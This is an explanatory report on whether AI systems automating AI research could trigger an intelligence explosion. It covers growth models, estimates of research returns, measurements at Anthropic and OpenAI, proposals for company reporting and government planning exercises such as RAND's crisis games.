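# Economic planning, research funding and international coordination if AI speeds up its own development

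## The feedback loop and why it matters for government plans

In the artificial intelligence (AI) research feedback loop, AI systems carry out research that yields better AI systems, which then carry out more research. In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. That term now usually means an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. AI companies already hand a growing share of their own research to AI systems, so Good's speculation is now a practical matter for finance ministries, research agencies and diplomats.

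The feedback loop matters in practice because governments plan ahead. Economic planning here means preparing budgets, taxes, benefits, infrastructure and monetary policy, not centrally directing production. Most of this planning assumes that output will grow over the next decade at roughly the pace of the last one. A loop that sped up technology, and with it the economy, would make that assumption wrong.

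### Why progress needs more and more researchers

An economy can grow by adding workers and machines, or by using better methods to get more out of the ones it has. Research supplies those methods. Once someone has found a hardier seed or a faster chip design, every farm or factory can use it at the same time. Economists therefore treat new ideas as the main source of long-run growth in income per person.

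Finding new ideas requires a growing number of researchers. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb expressed the growth rate of a technology as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. If the number of researchers climbs while the growth rate stays flat, productivity per researcher must be falling. They found this pattern in computer chips, agriculture and drug development. The regular doubling of chip density known as Moore's law came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

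Rich countries have so far kept up with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas by training more scientists. This is slow and cannot go on for ever in countries whose populations have stopped growing. AI systems that do research could offset it, because a company can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow. Whether technology then speeds up depends on whether this artificial workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty. Economists summarise the balance between the two in a number called the returns to research effort, r. If research is fully automated, r above 1 means that technological progress accelerates.

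### How the loop works

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism in the most detail. Its 22 authors include the academic computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies building these AI systems.

The loop begins when a company trains a model that can do some of the work of AI research, such as writing code, running experiments or monitoring the training of other models. The company runs many copies of the model, and this larger effective research staff finds better algorithms, training data and code. The company builds these improvements into its next model, which can do more of the work, and the cycle repeats. A company can use better software in its research almost at once, whereas better chips require factories and data centres that take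 years to build. Chan and colleagues therefore concentrate on a loop that runs through software alone.

AI companies could have a very large staff of artificial researchers. By one estimate, OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On one test of AI research skills, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the output of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten in either direction. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The comparison holds only if future models reach expert level at about today's running costs, and token counts give little indication of how many artificial researchers would duplicate one another's work.

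Engineers have long used better chips to design better chips, so this kind of feedback is not new. AI could differ in how much of the work it automates. When a tool speeds up a tenth of a research process, the people doing the other nine tenths still set the pace. As the automated share rises, each improvement in the AI speeds up more of the process.

### Four frictions

Chan and colleagues name four things that could slow the loop or stop it.

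The diminishing returns that Bloom and co-authors measured also apply to AI research. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, and a million of them working at once will repeat each other's experiments or wait for each other's results. Existing estimates of r for AI on balance suggest that progress would accelerate after full automation. But they rely on limited data from years when companies were also buying far more computing power, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from the added computing power.

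Compute, the hardware and computing time used to build and run AI systems, limits how many ideas anyone can test. If experiments must grow in proportion to the biggest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone cannot produce an explosion. If small experiments reliably show what will work in large models, software alone might be enough. Nobody outside the companies has the data to settle this. Training data is also a limit, because the supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies have got round the shortage by letting models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that pass an automatic check. This can be slower in biology, where the check may be a laboratory experiment that takes weeks.

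Some tasks may also resist automation, and a few of them can become bottlenecks that slow down the whole research process. Suppose that programming takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it instantaneous, while the other work takes as long as before. The team then works twice as fast, and no further improvement in programming will make it any faster. Theoretical work suggests that automation could overcome bottlenecks if it spread quickly enough through both software and hardware research, but there are no good measurements of which tasks will be hard to automate.

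Finally, some processes take time. A training run for a leading model can last three months or more, however many researchers are available. But companies can improve a finished model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch, and more efficient training shortens the run. It is unknown how much these methods can reduce the delay.

Chan and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion through software is possible and consistent with the evidence. They add that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to start one, though newer systems are probably getting close.

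### What growth rates mean for a budget

Small differences in growth rates become large differences in output over time. At a yearly growth rate g, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. Economists often set the threshold for "explosive growth" at 30 percent a year, about ten times the current growth rate of world output.

| Yearly growth | Output doubles in | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
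| 2 percent | 35 years | 1.2 times the start |
| 3 percent | 23 years | 1.3 times the start |
| 10 percent | 7.3 years | 2.6 times the start |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | 13.8 times the start |

At 2 percent annual growth, a pension system has a working lifetime to adjust to an economy twice the size. At 30 percent, the economy would double within one parliamentary term. Output would grow almost fourfold between the award of a five-year research grant and its final report, and a treaty that took five years to negotiate would regulate technology from a time when the economy was much smaller.

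Harm could also arrive faster than protection. For example, Chan and colleagues note that AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. Because legal and physical safeguards take years to set up, Chan and colleagues infer that governments must prepare them before the acceleration and decide later whether to activate them.

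### What the companies and their evaluators have measured

Until autumn 2026, the case for the feedback loop was mostly theoretical. Internal measurements from two companies then became public, and they suggest a real but partial speed-up.

The fullest outside examination covers Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, placed a small team at the company for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, gives the underlying figures. On an index that combines many benchmark tests into one score, Anthropic's models have gained 1.9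 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were near 1.3 or near 3.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Its evaluators are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but they think causes other than AI probably played a part in late 2025. They also report that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, they saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

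Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including an analysis of bottlenecks. As a result, outsiders can check the benchmark trend but not the reasoning that persuaded the evaluators. The trend also weakens when METR includes models from all developers, with the factor falling to 1.4.

That drop leaves room for another explanation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments continued into November 2026, that OpenAI's scores began to climb about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Nobody attributed that change to AI systems doing research. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, so its speed-up could be the same one-time gain from reasoning training,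 a year later. This explanation fits the public scores well, but it cannot account for evidence that only METR has seen. A few more years of data would distinguish the two explanations, because the pace should stay constant after a one-time gain but keep rising if a feedback loop is working.

The same uncertainty applies to the boldest forecasts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and writes in a personal capacity. The extrapolation depends on compounding, and a single doubling of speed does not show that a second will follow. Forecasts have also been too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety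 researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate and can plausibly attribute the speedup to automated research. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra compared the policy with METR's report and judged that the company had already crossed the threshold.

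According to Anthropic's own figures, reported by Chan and colleagues, AI systems' share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. These figures measure how much of the work AI does better than they measure how fast the work advances, because a team can write ten times the code without making ten times the discoveries. Surveying staff does not solve this problem. When Anthropic used a survey of model use in a February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people's answers to such surveys were hard to calibrate.

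OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released on 6 September, reported that by mid-August the company's research division was running 3.1 working days of AI agent time for each day of human labour. (An agent is an AI system that pursues a task through many steps.) The November instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

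Agents still often need human help with longer tasks. In the six months before the September post, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out cases with uncertain outcomes, so the percentages are approximate. The company expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks, an example of the third friction within an AI company.

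### Does AI improve itself?

Companies and commentators often call the loop "recursive self-improvement". In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the phrase is an overstatement. Salvaggio attributes recent gains largely to a training method that rewards a model when a computer can verify its answer. The method works well for programming and many benchmarks, but not for choosing a worthwhile question or noticing that a line of work has failed. Salvaggio cites an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished conference papers and asked the papers' human authors to grade the results. The agents could build the technical apparatus for a study, but they did not change course when an approach was plainly fruitless. Salvaggio warns that a system that sets its own tasks and marks its own work may end up repeating itself.

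OpenAI's data partly support this. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents produce, and people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. But a loop can speed up research well before it runs by itself, because people can choose the questions while AI shortens the months of work that follow. Salvaggio's objection does count against self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without more human researchers or computing power from outside the loop, and which no company has shown.

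No one has shown that faster AI research makes the whole economy grow faster. METR measured scores on well-specified tasks and is uncertain how they relate to wider real-world ability. For a better model to raise national output, firms have to adopt it and reorganise their work around it, and many will run into limits unrelated to intelligence. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI generally superior to people might not greatly accelerate technology, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory approval all take time. A government could therefore face very rapid change in software, cyber security and some sciences while economic growth hardly changed. Growth could also follow too soon for the government's usual planning cycle.

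### Three questions for governments

A government budget built only for 2 percent growth fails if the feedback loop takes hold, but budgeting for 30 percent means spending money that may never arrive. One alternative is to prepare plans that take effect when a measured quantity crosses an agreed level. This requires someone outside the AI companies who can measure the right quantity.

If AI makes some kinds of research cheap, governments may do more good by spending on the remaining bottlenecks, such as laboratory experiments, or on safety work that companies have less reason to fund.

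Governments must also decide what to agree with other countries. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who feared this might act first. It is also hard to decide what an agreement should limit. When OpenAI tightened security around its Astra models in August, the computing power assigned to training and experiments with them fell by 59 percent in a week, but increased use by other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. An agreement that restricted one class of model would have to specify how the owners may use the freed chips.

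## A growth model of automated research, tested against 2026 data

Growth economists have worked out when AI research would speed itself up and when it would slow down. The outcome depends on a few numbers, which several groups tried to estimate in 2026 from data on current AI systems. Many of the estimates are close to the threshold between the two outcomes, so figures that companies have not published could change which one is forecast.

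### One technology that improves itself

The simplest model has a single technology at level A. For AI software, A can stand for efficiency: if a new program does the same work on half the chips, A has doubled. Chan and colleagues write its progress as

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

where E is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

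While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Under full automation, E rises in proportion to A, because doubling software efficiency doubles the number of artificial researchers the same chips can run. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β). The exponent is positive when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is above 1.

Suppose the power is 0.4, for example with λ = 1.4 and β = 1, so that r is 1.4. If A first doubles in 12 months, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.4, or 1.32, over that time. The second doubling takes 12 / 1.32 = 9.1 months and the third takes 6.9. With a power of −0.3 (λ = 0.7, β = 1 and r = 0.7), the second doubling takes 14.8 months and the third 18.2. The technology still improves, but each gain in efficiency adds too few researchers to keep up with the rising difficulty.

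In the accelerating case, the doubling times shrink so fast that an endless series of them adds up to only about 50 months, at which point the equation makes A infinite. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, used an equation of this kind to re-examine Good's prediction, and some economists reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this result. No real technology could follow the curve to its end, because researchers have to solve some problems one after another and chips have a top speed, so r must eventually drop below 1. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the limits on parallel research as a reason to expect any explosion later than the standard equation implies.

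### Estimates of r

Economists estimate r from historical data by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published estimates for software and adds a new one.

| What researchers measured | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
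| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision, separate estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Cost of running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Chan and colleagues rely on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three fields of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9, though only the uncertainty range for language models lies wholly above 1. Their averages across the fields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, almost the same as in the accelerating example. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues calculate that, from this starting rate, AI progress would become ten times faster in about 17 months if research were fully automated and chips and data were not in short supply.

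This calculation relies on some weak measurements. Ho and Whitfill used the number of people publishing papers as a proxy for research effort, so the result depends on where they drew the boundary of each field. Most estimates also track the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. The number of automated researchers a company can employ depends more directly on the computing power needed to run the finished model, and nobody knows whether the returns to research are the same for training and running.

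Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, therefore measured the cost of running AI at a given level of performance. This cost fell about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these two rates is 1.07. On this estimate, doubling the total amount of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and an explosion requires it to become at least twice as efficient.

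### Several sectors and a second loop

A one-technology model leaves out most of the economy. AI also depends on better chips and the money to pay for them. An earlier review by Trammell and Korinek found that fully automating production would by itself greatly raise the growth rate, because machines could build more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

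*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of automation in one model. AI software, computer hardware and the rest of the economy each have their own research, with its own rate of diminishing returns. AI takes over some share of the tasks in every sector. In the technological loop, better software and chips increase the supply of AI labour, which then works in all the sectors, including software and hardware. In the economic loop, AI labour raises output, some of the added output pays for more chips, and the chips run more AI labour.

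The four economists call growth "explosive" if its rate keeps rising, whatever its level. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) used the word for world output growing 30 percent a year. An economy that only just crossed the 2026 threshold might take many decades to reach very rapid growth.

Growth becomes explosive when the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a compact version of the condition:

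ρ(M) > 1

M is a table with a row and a column for everything that accumulates, such as software, chips and data. Each entry gives the percentage by which progress in the row's item speeds up when the column's item grows by 1 percent. The table's dominant eigenvalue, ρ, measures how strongly these items together amplify their own growth.

With some simplifications the condition fits on one line:

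r_S f_S + r_H f_H + (r_A / ℓ) f_A + f_Y > 1

Here f is the share of tasks that AI performs in software research (S), hardware research (H), research on methods used in the rest of the economy (A) and ordinary production (Y). The labour share, ℓ, is the part of national income that goes to workers. Each r is the returns to research effort in that sector, so automation has the largest effect where those returns are highest.

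Chip density doubled about every two years, or roughly 35 percent a year, while the number of researchers behind it grew about 7 percent a year, so hardware has an r of about 5. For the economy as a whole, the work of Bloom and co-authors implies an r of about a third, which gives a weight of about 0.5 when the labour share is 0.6. Software might have an r of 1.3. If AI performs the same share f of tasks everywhere, the left side is (1.3 + 5 + 0.5 + 1) × f, or 7.8f, which passes 1 when f is about 13 percent.

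Davidson and co-authors arrive at the same 13 percent in their full calibration. Their plain-language column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, adds that automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns in chip research decline slowly. The one-line version gives a ratio of 5 against production and about 10 against research on general production methods, so the multiple depends on the comparison.

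Near the threshold for explosive growth, the model's results are very sensitive to the share of tasks automated. Automating 8 percent of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate, and another 5 percentage points make growth explosive. A statistical office that misjudged the automated share by a few points could not tell a finance ministry whether to expect doubled or explosive growth. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere produce infinite output within six years. The simulation ignores bottlenecks, and the four economists present it as an illustration of what is possible.

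### The weak-link objection

The 13 percent threshold depends on how well work on one task can substitute for work on another. Davidson and colleagues assume a "Cobb-Douglas" production function, in which a 1 percent increase in AI labour always raises output by the same percentage, however much AI labour there already is. Unlimited AI work on a few tasks can then make up for scarce human work on all the others. Few real processes allow this much substitution. For example, a drug company can't produce a new drug without patients willing to join a trial, however many excellent chemists it has.

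Aghion, Jones and Jones drew on the economist William Baumol's observation that activities that are essential but hard to improve come to limit growth. They concluded that this effect can prevent explosive growth when research is automated. Jones and Tonetti (2026) develop the argument in an early draft, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, using historical data for key sectors of the US economy. They find that automation has helped mainly by shifting work to machines, which improve quickly. But if tasks are "weak links", each necessary to the result, then each additional AI worker adds less than the one before, and the extra growth diminishes.

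How much a weak link limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can replace another. At σ = 0, the tasks must be done in fixed proportions. For σ between 0 and 1, Tadepalli calculates that if AI performed a share a of a research team's tasks instantly and for free, and the people moved to the remaining tasks, the team's output would rise by a factor of at most (1 − a)^(−1/(1−σ)).

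| Share of research tasks automated | Largest possible gain, σ = 0 | Largest possible gain, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 percent | 1.15 times | 1.4 times |
| 50 percent | 2 times | 5.9 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times | about 134,000 times |

In the Cobb-Douglas model, 13 percent automation sets off an explosion, but with weak links it allows a one-time gain of at most 40 percent. This objection rules out the 13 percent figure as a forecast. It weakens the case for an explosion much less, because the ceiling on gains rises steeply as automation spreads. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks are important but reply that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The dispute then depends on the speed of automation, which researchers can try to measure.

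Tadepalli attempted this with a model in which two things must both improve quickly: efficiency (the amount of research each chip supports) and capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all). If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people still limit research. When capability improves alone, companies spread the same chips over more tasks, and total research hardly grows.

Tadepalli measured capability with METR's "time horizon", the length of tasks, measured by how long they take people, that a model completes with 50 percent success. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and better software accounts for a little under half of that growth. Given how task lengths are distributed in METR's tests, each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. At this pace, the ceiling imposed by weak links rises about 3.5 times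 as fast as an explosion requires, with a 95 percent interval from 0.6 to 8.2. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, just above the threshold.

When Tadepalli drew values at random from the plausible range of each input, both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 draws. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 percent. Tadepalli stresses that the 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges reflect scattered and noisy studies. The model also assumes that some tasks always need people. It treats AI that chooses research directions better than the best scientists as merely more efficient at that task, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement.

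On this evidence, weak links look less decisive for AI research than they did in theory, though they may matter far more in other fields. Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University who co-wrote the 2019 chapter with Aghion, shows that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. A field whose experiments take months could gain little from the same model that transforms programming. The newer work gives better reasons for the verdict that Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reached in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They judged most objections to explosive growth unlikely to be decisive and called such growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence unwarranted.

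### The September test

Cunningham (METR) and colleagues asked whether the loop in which AI speeds up its own development is already strong enough to sustain itself. They held the number of researchers and the stock of chips constant and traced the effect of an improvement through one cycle of the loop.

More research effort produces more efficient algorithms, which produce more capable models. In the data, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so tripling the effort should triple the efficiency. Tripling the efficiency adds about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. To complete the loop, those 7 points must make research about three times as productive, or about 15 percent more productive for each point.

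Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much each point currently adds to productivity by comparing two Anthropic models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI for experienced programmers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's technical staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. To reach 15 percent per point, the staff would have had to become roughly ten times as productive.

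The 9 percent is probably too high for the period it covers. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains. Researchers' work is also only one input, and making them four times as productive does not give them four times as many chips. But the 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and a point at the top of the index probably adds more than a point at the bottom. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

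The 15 percent threshold is no more certain. It is based on a 2024 estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year in the first stage of training. Ho's 2026 estimate for the whole process of building a model is ten times a year. With that number, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be strong enough to meet it. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not give the starting share, so outsiders cannot work out how much this added to total effort.

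AI research had probably not become self-sustaining by mid-2026, but the margin is too small to base plans on. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed does not change this conclusion, because leading companies have been adding staff and chips.

### Whether chips limit the loop

The models described so far mostly treat computing power as a way to run artificial researchers, but researchers also need it for experiments. By one estimate, experiments took 90 percent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and the final training of its models took 10 percent.

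Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated in 2025 how easily research labour can replace experimental computing power. When one input becomes more expensive relative to the other, a company that can substitute will use less of it, and the size of this shift shows how interchangeable the two are. Their estimates ranged from no substitution to fairly easy substitution. The result depends largely on whether they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the biggest training runs, which is one of the frictions in the feedback loop described earlier.

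More efficient algorithms do not remove this constraint by themselves. Chan and colleagues point out that they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs by the same proportion, so an experiment that had to use a tenth of the full run's compute still does. Better ways to predict full-scale results from small experiments would help, and researchers can already make such predictions for some questions.

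Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now describe the 2025 result as inconclusive and suggest how to settle the question. A company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Using AI agents as the labour would make this cheaper. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would advance with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or twice both. If doubling the staff alone achieved little but doubling both achieved a great deal, computing power would be the bottleneck.

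Whether chips limit the feedback loop in AI research matters for economic planning because it affects how visible an explosion in AI progress would be. A loop limited by chips needs new factories, power stations and data centres, which appear in investment statistics, but one that runs through software could speed up inside existing buildings and might not show up in those statistics.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

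Even if the loop sustains itself, its gains might stay within the AI industry. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that raise output across the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could become very good at tuning training code, and at other work where a computer can check the answer, while improving much more slowly at running a hospital or managing a building site.

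Broad capabilities will also accelerate only if gains in algorithmic efficiency keep carrying over to practical work. That might stop if practical skills depend on data that the loop does not produce. Narrow systems could also produce broad gains. For example, one used to improve a benchmark score might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples, which would be useful almost everywhere.

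The narrow loop could also produce progress in spurts. Suppose a piece of low-level software uses the chips at 50 percent of their theoretical speed. AI agents might quickly bring it close to 100 percent, and progress would look explosive for a few months, but the speed could not double again. Companies would then depend on advances in parts of the work where AI helps less. A government that saw one spurt in the data could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

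There is little sign of broad acceleration so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three. These gains are small next to a 30 percent growth rate. Such figures also give poor early warning, because a narrow acceleration would begin in company laboratories and reach the national accounts late, if at all.

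### The figures governments lack

A finance ministry could do the calculations in this section in an afternoon if it had the inputs. AI companies hold most of them.

| Missing figure | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the cost of running leading models at fixed performance | Whether r for efficiency is above or below 1 |
| Research spending divided among staff, experiments and AI labour | How fast total research effort grows, and how much AI adds to it |
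| Share of technical advances that AI produces | How close the loop is to running without people |
| Size of useful experiments relative to full training runs | Whether chips limit a software loop |
| Output gained by firms for each improvement in AI capability | Whether acceleration would reach wages and tax revenue |

Measuring how fast the cost of running models falls deserves priority. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing this rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 percent. An explosion occurred in none of the runs with efficiency progress in the slowest fifth and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten.

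Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring AI companies to send standard reports to officials and independent auditors. Companies would disclose how they divide research spending, how much chips, data and slow processes limit them, what fraction of research contributions comes from AI and how quickly their algorithms improve. They would also explain how they decide to give AI systems a larger role in their research, who oversees those systems and what incidents have occurred. Current rules either do not adequately cover AI that companies use internally or do not specify which indicators to report.

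Reports might not be enough, because a company could choose definitions that suited it. Anthropic, for instance, has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it published only the totals, which Tadepalli could not use to measure the automated share. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments could also place independent supervisors inside some companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. The strictest rules would apply only to companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research or pass a set level of ability.

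Detailed reports would reveal commercial secrets, and a company that lost its lead through a leak would have good reason to resist the next request. Confidential reporting reduces this risk but prevents outside economists from checking the results. Yearly reports may also be too infrequent. In the accelerating example above, the second and third doublings together take 16 months, so a ministry would get only one or two readings while the technology quadrupled.

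Governments can start measuring efficiency, the most valuable figure, without any new law. Tadepalli's estimate relied mainly on public prices for running open-weight models, which anyone can download. Adjusted for better hardware, the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell about 3.2-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. A statistical office could update this series every quarter and extend it to more kinds of work. It would still need AI companies' help to learn whether their unreleased models improve at the same rate.

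## Planning exercises: RAND's crisis games and a European scenario study

Governments have to pass budgets before anyone has the data to show whether an intelligence explosion is under way. Two planning methods don't require a forecast. In a crisis game, people act out their response to an invented event and discover what they would lack if it happened. RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, uses these games to study advanced AI. In a scenario study, analysts describe several different futures and look for policies that would be useful in all of them. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, has written one for Europe.

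### How RAND's games work

RAND's "Day After" games simulate a meeting held at the start of a crisis involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the format. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, the US president's chief aide on security, and the players work out what the crisis means for the country.

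A session lasts two hours. According to Richard Girven, who works on the games at RAND, the team had run 52 sessions by October 2025, using nine scenarios. These took more than 1,400 hours of players' time, an average of at least 13 players a session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. The short format fits into a senior official's day, but it mostly captures first reactions.

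RAND published its main report on the economy, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, Shenk, Girven and Smith, 2026), in November 2026. It draws on 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. In both scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society", advanced AI causes severe economic disruption. RAND paid for the work from its own funds.

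### One scenario from shock to decision

Two Moonshots, an earlier scenario about the race to build AGI, shows how a game gets from an opening shock to a decision. At the start, China announces a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within twelve months. A US company then claims that it has already done so and asks Washington for immediate support.

The players have to decide whether to believe the company, what help to give it and how to respond to China, and each decision depends on the others. If the company's claim is true, the United States may already be ahead and should perhaps concentrate on protecting the technology. If the claim is false or exaggerated, public money would go to a company that had taken advantage of the situation to ask for it. The players cannot test the claim themselves, and by the time anyone could, China's programme would be under way.

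RAND ran this scenario six times. Girven reports that the same needs kept coming up: a credible way to verify technical claims, a standing arrangement for dealing with the leading AI companies, rapid analysis of AI threats, and the ability to act quickly. Verification is the hardest of these to set up at short notice. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to reach an uncertain estimate. A government that started looking for evaluators on the day of the announcement would have to make its first decisions without them.

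The same problem would arise in an economic crisis. Suppose several large employers announced on the same day that AI would replace their office staff. A finance ministry would need to know whether these employers could do this, how many others would follow, and how soon. As the growth models showed, much of that information belongs to AI companies.

### Why safety nets might fail

In nearly all 26 economic games, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets. Sytsma and co-authors conclude more broadly that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

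Unemployment insurance works best when people lose jobs one firm at a time and can look for similar work elsewhere. If AI takes over a whole occupation, the similar work disappears too, and retraining takes longer than the benefits last. Emergency powers also let a government act fast only for a limited period. That suits a flood or a bank run, after which people return to their old jobs, but if demand for human labour fell permanently, the powers would run out while it was still low.

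The money for benefits could also run short. Wenger (2026) notes in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* that taxes on labour provide two-thirds of US federal revenue, so job losses that raise spending on benefits would also cut the revenue that pays for them.

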